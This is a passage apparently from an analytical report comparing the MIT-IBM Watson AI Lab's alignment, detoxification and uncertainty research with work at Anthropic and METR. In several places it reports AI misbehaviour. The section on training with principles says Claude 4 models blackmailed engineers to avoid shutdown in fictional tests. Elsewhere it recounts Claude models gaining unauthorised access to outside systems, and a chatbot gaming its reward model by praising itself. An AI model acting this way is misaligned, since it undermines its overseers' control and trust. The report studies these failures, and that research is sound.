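4. They trained it again to give longer, more detailed answers.

People wrote fewer than 300 lines in total for Dromedary. On a multiple-choice test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it scored 83 percent, compared with 77 percent for the base model and 87 percent for ChatGPT. It also scored higher than GPT-4 on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, although with a modified way of ranking the answers. When it wrote its own answers to the truthfulness questions, 61 percent were both truthful and informative, compared with 84 percent for Vicuna, a much smaller model trained on ChatGPT conversations.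 Dromedary also sometimes made up information, which violated the principles it was trained to follow.

The same eight authors went further in *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023), which the first author worked on as an intern at the lab. Anthropic's Constitutional AI had already used written principles to decide which of two responses was better, but its reward model never saw the principles. SALMON's reward model receives them along with each response:

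- Ordinary reward model: score = r(request, response)
- SALMON: score = r(request, response, principles)

To train the reward model, the researchers generated two responses to each request and had a language model choose between them under one principle at a time. The difference between the log probabilities of the two choices measured how strongly that principle favoured one response. They then picked a random set of principles, reversed some of them, and labelled the pair according to whichever principle in the set most strongly favoured one response.

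Suppose conciseness favours response A by 2 points and honesty favours response B by 3. Response A is better if the set of principles contains only conciseness, but B is better if it contains both. The reward model therefore has to read the principles to predict the label, and cannot just learn what a good response usually looks like.

This lets researchers change what the reward model rewards without collecting new labels. During training, the chatbot learned to get high scores without giving better answers, for example by praising itself at the end of a response. The researchers added principles against self-praise, vague advice and unnecessary extra examples, and kept the same reward model.

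The resulting chatbot, Dromedary-2, scored 7.4 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4. Reinforcement learning had raised its score from 6.9, which was also the score of LLaMA-2-Chat, a chatbot built on the same base model. GPT-4 itself scored 9.0. Dromedary-2's result was good for an open model in 2023, but the paper left human evaluation to future work.

SALMON also saved fewer human labels than its main comparison suggests. The comparison lists Dromedary-2 as using no human preference labels, but the reward model's early training included 160,000 human preferences that Anthropic had published. SALMON usefully avoided collecting new preferences for its own model, but it did not show that a chatbot can be trained without any human preferences.

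SALMON directly extends Dromedary, but the same people wrote both, so it is not evidence of wider uptake. Both papers tested models from 2023, so the results don't show how well the methods would work on the much stronger models of 2026. Frontier labs now commonly use written principles in training, but the MIT-IBM lab can't take credit for the idea because Constitutional AI came first.

### When "alignment" means learning skills

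LAB (Large-scale Alignment for chatBots) is the method behind InstructLab, an open-source project from IBM and Red Hat for adding knowledge and skills to language models. Sudalairaj, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2024), in *LAB*, listed the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and IBM Research as their affiliations. Although the method has "alignment" in its name, the paper is mainly about instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of tasks and good responses.

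LAB organises tasks in a tree with three main branches: knowledge, foundational skills such as mathematics, and skills that combine the two, such as writing a company email about quarterly results. People add a task by supplying one to three examples. A "teacher" model then writes similar questions, discards bad ones, answers the rest and grades its answers from 1 to 3. For specialist subjects, it works from documents that people supply, so its training doesn't need to have covered the subject.

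Working through the tree one task at a time gives rarer tasks their share of the data. A teacher model given randomly mixed examples tends to repeat the kinds of question it produces most readily. The researchers used Mixtral, an open model, to generate 1.2 million examples task by task. They avoided GPT-4 because its terms restrict using its output to train other models. They trained the student model on knowledge first and combined skills second, mixing in earlier examples so that it would not forget them.

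One LAB model, Merlinite-7B, scored 7.66 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.34 for the best earlier model built on the same base. A larger one, Labradorite-13B, scored 7.23, while its closest competitor scored 7.20. The researchers had used MT-Bench to choose which saved version of each LAB model to keep, which favours LAB in this comparison and could account for Labradorite's 0.03-point lead.

The papers on Dromedary and LAB use "alignment" in different senses. The Dromedary paper defines it as making a model comprehensive, respectful and compliant, and explicitly distinguishes this from following simple instructions. LAB's prompts tell the teacher model to avoid harmful content, but none of its six benchmarks measures harmlessness.

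| Method | What "alignment" mostly means | What people provide | What the main tests measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dromedary | Helpful, ethical and reliable answers | 16 principles, 195 prompts, 5 examples | Truthfulness, harmlessness, helpfulness |
| SALMON | Following human values and intentions | 31 principles, 6 examples, plus existing preference data | Conversation, reasoning, coding, truthfulness |
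| LAB | Following instructions and learning skills | A tree of tasks, examples and documents | Conversation, knowledge, reasoning |

Dromedary and SALMON are more relevant to the lab's safety record than LAB because they are closer to what safety researchers usually mean by alignment. LAB helps companies adapt a model to their work, but a model that follows instructions better may also follow harmful ones better. SALMON also aims to supervise future models on tasks too hard for people to judge, but its benchmarks didn't test that.

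InstructLab shows that IBM and Red Hat put LAB to practical use, but it is weaker evidence that outside researchers adopted it. The models in the LAB paper were built on Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, both from 2023.

### Steering a model away from toxic text

SASA (self-disciplined autoregressive sampling) reduces toxic output without retraining the language model or adding a second one. Ko, Chen and colleagues presented it in *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (2024). The lab partly funded the work and also funded Ko's doctorate.

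The method uses the language model's own internal representation of a text, which is a long list of numbers. The researchers ran about two million human-rated comments through the model and calculated the boundary that best separates the toxic ones from the rest. The margin, m, is a text's distance from this boundary, positive on the non-toxic side and negative on the toxic side.

A language model writes one token at a time and gives each possible next token a score. SASA calculates the margin that the text would have after each candidate token, converts these margins into shares that add up to 1, and adjusts the scores:

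new score = original score + β × share

β sets the strength of the adjustment. If β is 100 and two equally likely tokens have shares of 0.02 and 0.01, their scores rise by 2 and 1, and the first, less toxic token becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the second. Ko and colleagues proved that this rule gives the best trade-off between keeping the expected share high and staying close to the model's original probabilities. The proof covers only the choice of each token, so it doesn't guarantee that the finished text is harmless.

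The main comparison was with RAD, which uses a separate reward model to adjust the scores. Toxicity is the highest toxicity score among the 25 completions for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Perplexity is lower when a larger model assigns the text a higher probability, so lower values suggest more fluent writing.

| Model and prompts | Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, challenging | None | 0.87 | 5.28 |
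| Llama-2-7B, challenging | RAD, β = 500 | 0.481 | 7.33 |
| Llama-2-7B, challenging | SASA, β = 500 | 0.426 | 7.20 |
| GPT2-Large, non-toxic | None | 0.327 | 6.62 |
| GPT2-Large, non-toxic | RAD, β = 500 | 0.114 | 10.05 |
| GPT2-Large, non-toxic | SASA, β = 50 | 0.191 | 10.16 |
| GPT2-Large, non-toxic | SASA, β = 500 | 0.083 | 12.12 |

On the challenging prompts, SASA's output was less toxic and slightly more fluent than RAD's at the strongest setting. On GPT2-Large with non-toxic prompts, SASA reached the lowest toxicity, but RAD's output was clearly less toxic at a similar level of fluency. SASA was also faster than RAD, though it used slightly more memory. Llama-2-7B took 3.1 hours with SASA, 5.6 with RAD and 2.9 with neither.

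SASA worked best on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model that already had safety training. Toxicity on the challenging prompts fell from 0.727 to 0.234. The researchers suggested that such a model's internal representations separate toxic text more clearly.

These tests used completions of at most 20 tokens, judged by an automatic classifier. The classifier and the training comments both came from Jigsaw, a Google unit, so SASA may have learned to avoid what that classifier penalises more than what people find offensive. Toxic language is only one kind of harm, and a politely worded answer can still be dangerous. SASA also needs access to a model's internal representations, which users of closed models don't have. The newest model the paper tested was Llama 3.1, so its results don't show how well SASA works on models from 2025 or 2026.

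### Spotting confident mistakes

A common way to measure a language model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question several times. If the answers differ, the model is probably uncertain, but it can also give the same wrong answer every time. A March 2026 MIT News article, *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, describes a method that also asks other models the question. Two of the study's five authors worked at the lab, which partly funded the research.

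The method calculates a model's total uncertainty by adding two scores. The first measures how much the model's own answers vary, which the researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. The second, epistemic uncertainty, measures how far its answer differs in meaning from those of a small group of similar models. The researchers tried complicated ways of choosing the group, but taking models from different companies worked best. A high total is a warning that the answer may be wrong.

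Across ten tasks, including question answering, translation and mathematics, the combined score identified unreliable answers better than either score alone, according to MIT News. Computing it also often took fewer queries than measuring self-consistency alone.

The detailed results are more mixed. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports a measure called AUROC, which here is the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a correct one. Guessing would give 0.5. These are the figures for AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions:

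| Model | Own answers vary | Other models disagree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.764 | 0.520 | 0.753 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.716 | 0.506 | 0.768 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.645 | 0.639 | 0.750 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.810 | 0.447 | 0.833 |
| Granite 3.0 8B | 0.644 | 0.488 | 0.661 |

The total performed best for four of the five models and raised the average score from 0.716 to 0.753. By itself, disagreement between models was little better than guessing, but it helped in combination, presumably because it caught some of the mistakes that a model makes consistently. The method works less well on ambiguous questions, since two models can disagree when both are right. MIT News reports that disagreement works best when a question has one correct answer and may do worse on open-ended tasks.

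The method also can't detect a mistake that all the models share, which is a real risk because different companies train their models on much of the same public text. The research appeared in 2026, but the five models in the table are all small and date from 2024. Larger models make fewer simple factual errors, so their remaining mistakes may be ones that competing models also make.

Another approach is to train a model to report its own confidence accurately. Researchers at MIT CSAIL did this with RLCR, which rewards well-calibrated confidence scores, according to Techstrong.ai's *With an excess of confidence, Large Language Models (LLMs) can lie*. RLCR needs extra training, but it doesn't need other models to compare answers with. It is not clear that the MIT-IBM lab had any part in it.

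## How does its work compare with that of frontier labs and safety organisations?

The MIT-IBM lab and the frontier labs mostly studied different problems. The MIT-IBM lab worked on wrong, biased or toxic answers, mainly from image classifiers and small open language models. Frontier labs also study whether their most capable models might deceive people or act without permission, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates such models, checks some of their conclusions. The MIT-IBM lab contributed little on deception or unauthorised action, but it had the advantages of open methods and, for a narrow class of failures, proofs.

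| | The lab | Anthropic | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures studied | Small input changes, bias, toxic or unreliable answers | Deception and unauthorised action, among others | Misaligned models and AI that speeds up AI research |
| Models studied | Mostly image classifiers and small open language models | Its own Claude models | Frontier labs' models |
| Main output | Peer-reviewed papers and code | Models, research posts and risk reports | Outside assessments |
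| Main incentive | Results that IBM and member companies can use | Releasing its own models | Its donors' interest in safety |

### Bad answers and unauthorised actions

CROWN deals with classifiers that change their answer when someone slightly alters an image. Other lab projects were about bias. Jessy Han, a doctoral student profiled in the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's 2023–24 report, adapted a method from health care to study whether and when people reoffend after leaving prison. Han wanted to measure the influence of racial disparities, and particularly of COMPAS, an algorithm widely used to score people's risk of reoffending. Existing methods treated reoffending as a single yes-or-no event, although an arrest follows a series of decisions by bystanders and police.

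Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a different kind of failure. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, then discovered that it had missed some transcripts and found the fourth. It next scanned about 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that a first filter had flagged, and found no further cases of similar severity.

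A certificate that small pixel changes are harmless is irrelevant to such an incident. None of the eleven projects showcased in the lab's 2023–24 report deals with an agent that breaks into a system or hides what it has done. This is partly a matter of timing, since the image classifiers of 2018 could not take actions, and partly because only the developer has access to hundreds of millions of internal transcripts.

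Interpretability research at Anthropic has also moved towards such incidents. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim for a full understanding of neural networks, but now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic found this with Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved. By contrast, MAIA, an agent funded by the MIT-IBM lab, ran its experiments on vision models, which don't act on their own.

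### Two attempts to train on principles

The lab's and Anthropic's work overlapped most in training models on written principles. Both Dromedary and Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) added instructions to the prompt to encourage better answers, then removed them before training.

Dromedary's developers wanted a helpful chatbot without much human labelling, whereas Kutasov and colleagues wanted to stop models from doing things such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down, which Claude 4 models had sometimes done in fictional tests. They traced this behaviour mainly to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the tests gave the model tools and let it act.

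Their main experiments measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime:

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also explain the ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
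| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last row is the most interesting because the advice looked least like the tests. The user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, yet training on this text worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about the model's own dilemmas. It also did better on a separate, broader assessment of the model's behaviour. Training directly on test-like dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not on separate audits, so it could hide a problem without solving it.

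The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

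The lab's researchers tested Dromedary and its successor, SALMON, on questions and conversations, but Anthropic's experience with Claude 4 shows that good behaviour in conversation may not carry over to an agent with tools. That doesn't mean the lab's method would fail for agents, since the advice in Anthropic's best experiment was also conversational. The published tests don't show whether Dromedary would have behaved well as an agent with tools.

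Anthropic has not solved the problem either. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues used two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, because their initial training came before Anthropic published the test scenario. Outside researchers cannot retrain Claude to check the results, but they can repeat much of the MIT-IBM lab's work, which started from Meta's LLaMA models.

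### Proofs, risk reports and audits

Openness mattered in the dispute over CLEVER because Ian Goodfellow did not need permission from IBM or MIT to show that its scores could be too high. Anyone who doubts CROWN can also check its mathematics.

Frontier labs have to make decisions about systems for which no such proof exists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues, among other things, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also covers the review that a model goes through before the company's own staff use it. It lists several limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The conclusions are judgements about probability and much weaker than a certificate, but they concern the models that people actually use.

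An outsider can test such judgements only with the company's help. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did so for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

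METR had much more access for its next assessment, but its readers saw less of the evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but adds that those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

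The lab's showcased projects include no audit of this kind, and the lab would have been poorly suited to do one. It could not have audited IBM's models independently, because IBM funded it and IBM researchers took part in its projects. Competing companies would also have had little reason to show it their confidential data.

### What the lab's sponsors wanted

The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's work served IBM's own language models more directly than it served outside safety research. The lab says a significant part of its research improved the Granite models and watsonx, IBM's AI platform for businesses. The improvements included ways to measure reliability for safety and fairness, lower computing costs, and better handling of images and sound. In one application, a Granite model translated programs into Java from COBOL, an old language that banks and governments still use, and the lab's methods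 for compressing and running models reduced the cost.

The clearest example in trustworthy AI is a calibration method that Maohao Shen developed as a doctoral student and intern at the lab. IBM has used it in developing its foundation models, but the lab's report doesn't show how much it improved them. According to an MIT article, several other lab projects contributed to Granite Vision, a compact model for reading documents. In the same article, Cox, the lab's IBM director, said the effect of MIT-IBM research on IBM's language models "cannot be overstated". Cox also runs IBM's language model research, so he was well placed to judge that effect but had a strong interest in praising it.

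Commercially sponsored research can be as useful for safety as other research. A bank that uses a model to summarise contracts wants to know when a summary is wrong, and calibration can help with that. The member companies had co-funded more than 80 projects by 2023–24, which gave researchers problems from real businesses. But a sponsor has less reason to pay for research on dangers that its products don't yet pose, or that would fall mostly on other people.

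Frontier labs also have a conflict of interest, because a finding that a model is unsafe can delay its release. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that companies may hold back safety research to avoid helping competitors, or because writing a paper takes effort. METR has no model to sell, but it relies on donations and on the cooperation of the companies it assesses. These groups are not entirely separate, since Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety groups, also helped pay for MAIA.

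### What counts of safety papers can show

IBM looks like a leading safety organisation by number of articles. It ranks third among companies, with 241 articles from 2019 to 2024, on the *AI safety* page of the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Microsoft ranks second with 326.

That ranking depends heavily on the definition of AI safety. ETO's *How we define AI safety* explains that the field has no accepted boundary, so ETO wrote its own definition and refined it by having staff sort articles by hand. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* used a narrower definition, limited to work on making large-scale misuse or accidents unlikely. It found 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined between January 2022 and July 2024, or about 31 a year. IBM's 241 articles average 40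 a year, probably because ETO includes many papers on everyday robustness, fairness and reliability that the narrower study would leave out. The narrower study also missed anything the companies had not published as a paper.

ETO's figure for IBM covers the whole company, including work on robustness and fairness done outside the lab, and papers with MIT authors also count towards MIT. Neither institution's count therefore isolates the lab. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* placed MIT among the largest producers, and third after Google and Stanford when it counted only highly cited articles. ETO's later update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, lists Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the largest producers, and Carnegie Mellon as the leader for highly cited work.

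Another large comparison leaves IBM out altogether. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from 2020 to March 2025 and classified 1,178 as safety and reliability papers. They covered five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six universities, including MIT. The companies' safety papers had more citations in total than the universities', and this lead was larger than in generative AI research as a whole. Anthropic and OpenAI were influential despite having few papers of any kind (62 and 64 after adjusting for shared authorship), so the number of papers is a poor guide to influence. MIT's total may include some of the lab's work, but the study didn't set out to measure the lab.

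Other researchers select papers partly by organisation. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) draws papers from a list of groups that includes Anthropic, Meta, METR, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. This approach makes it easier to miss a paper on certification if its authors work somewhere few people consider a safety organisation.

### Was the lab working on the wrong problems?

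A critic could argue that the lab spent almost nine years on failures that matter less than those frontier labs now face. CROWN's guarantees don't extend to text generated by large language models, and the tests of SALMON and LAB didn't cover deception or unauthorised action.

The best reply is that ordinary failures are also harmful, and far more common. A wrong risk score can affect a prison sentence, and a confident mistake can mislead a patient. Frontier labs also have no guarantees for their largest models. They would have had no safety case if they had waited for methods that could be proved correct, but they have something better to move towards only because some researchers worked on proofs. The lab also deserves credit for training researchers, having supported more than 110 student theses across all its subjects by 2023–24.

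The defence is weaker on why the lab did so little work on highly capable models. The lab could not train a frontier model, but METR studies such models without training them. Dromedary used a model with 65 billion parameters, one of the larger models then available to academics, so lab researchers were not limited to small models. They could have tested open models for deception, or studied commercial models through the kind of access that MAIA had to GPT-4V. Their choice of subjects probably reflects what the professors wanted to study and what IBM and the members could use, at least as much as what was technically possible.

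### What the successor is likely to do

The 2026 agreement makes a turn towards frontier risks less likely. MIT Schwarzman College of Computing and IBM said the scope changed because AI is now in mainstream use and quantum computing is approaching practical use. In October 2025 the lab's IBM chair was Sriram Raghavan, who ran the company's AI research. Jay Gambetta, IBM's director of research, has replaced him at the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab, which lists Gambetta under quantum computing.

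The lab's AI researchers will work on small, efficient language models, aiming for reliability and transparency for businesses, according to StorageReview's *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab Expands Scope to Quantum, AI, and Algorithms*. This should suit work on calibration and spotting wrong answers, especially with Andreas as one of the two AI leads. The prospects for certification are less clear. The agenda includes optimisation, which verifiers rely on, but the applications listed for quantum algorithms are in materials science, chemistry and biology.

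Cox favours small models because, he told IBM Research, a model can match one ten times its size from a year earlier, so that 7 billion parameters now do what 70 billion did. He concluded that competing at the largest scale is expensive and any lead is short-lived. If he is right, methods that the lab tested on small models will soon apply to much more capable ones. But a small model that matches an earlier frontier model may also be able to break into computer systems, and if its weights are public, as Granite's are, its developer cannot withdraw it. The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab would then need the tests for unauthorised action that its predecessor mostly left to others.

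Cox also wants to recover some of the consistency and formal guarantees of ordinary software. IBM's Mellea project lets programmers call a language model through functions, as they would other code. One function might check an answer for hallucinations (made-up information) before a user sees it, either by asking another model or by switching on an add-on that makes the same model judge its own answer. Programmers could test and replace each function separately, which is hard to do with one long prompt. But the check would still depend on a language model's judgement, so it would not provide a formal guarantee.
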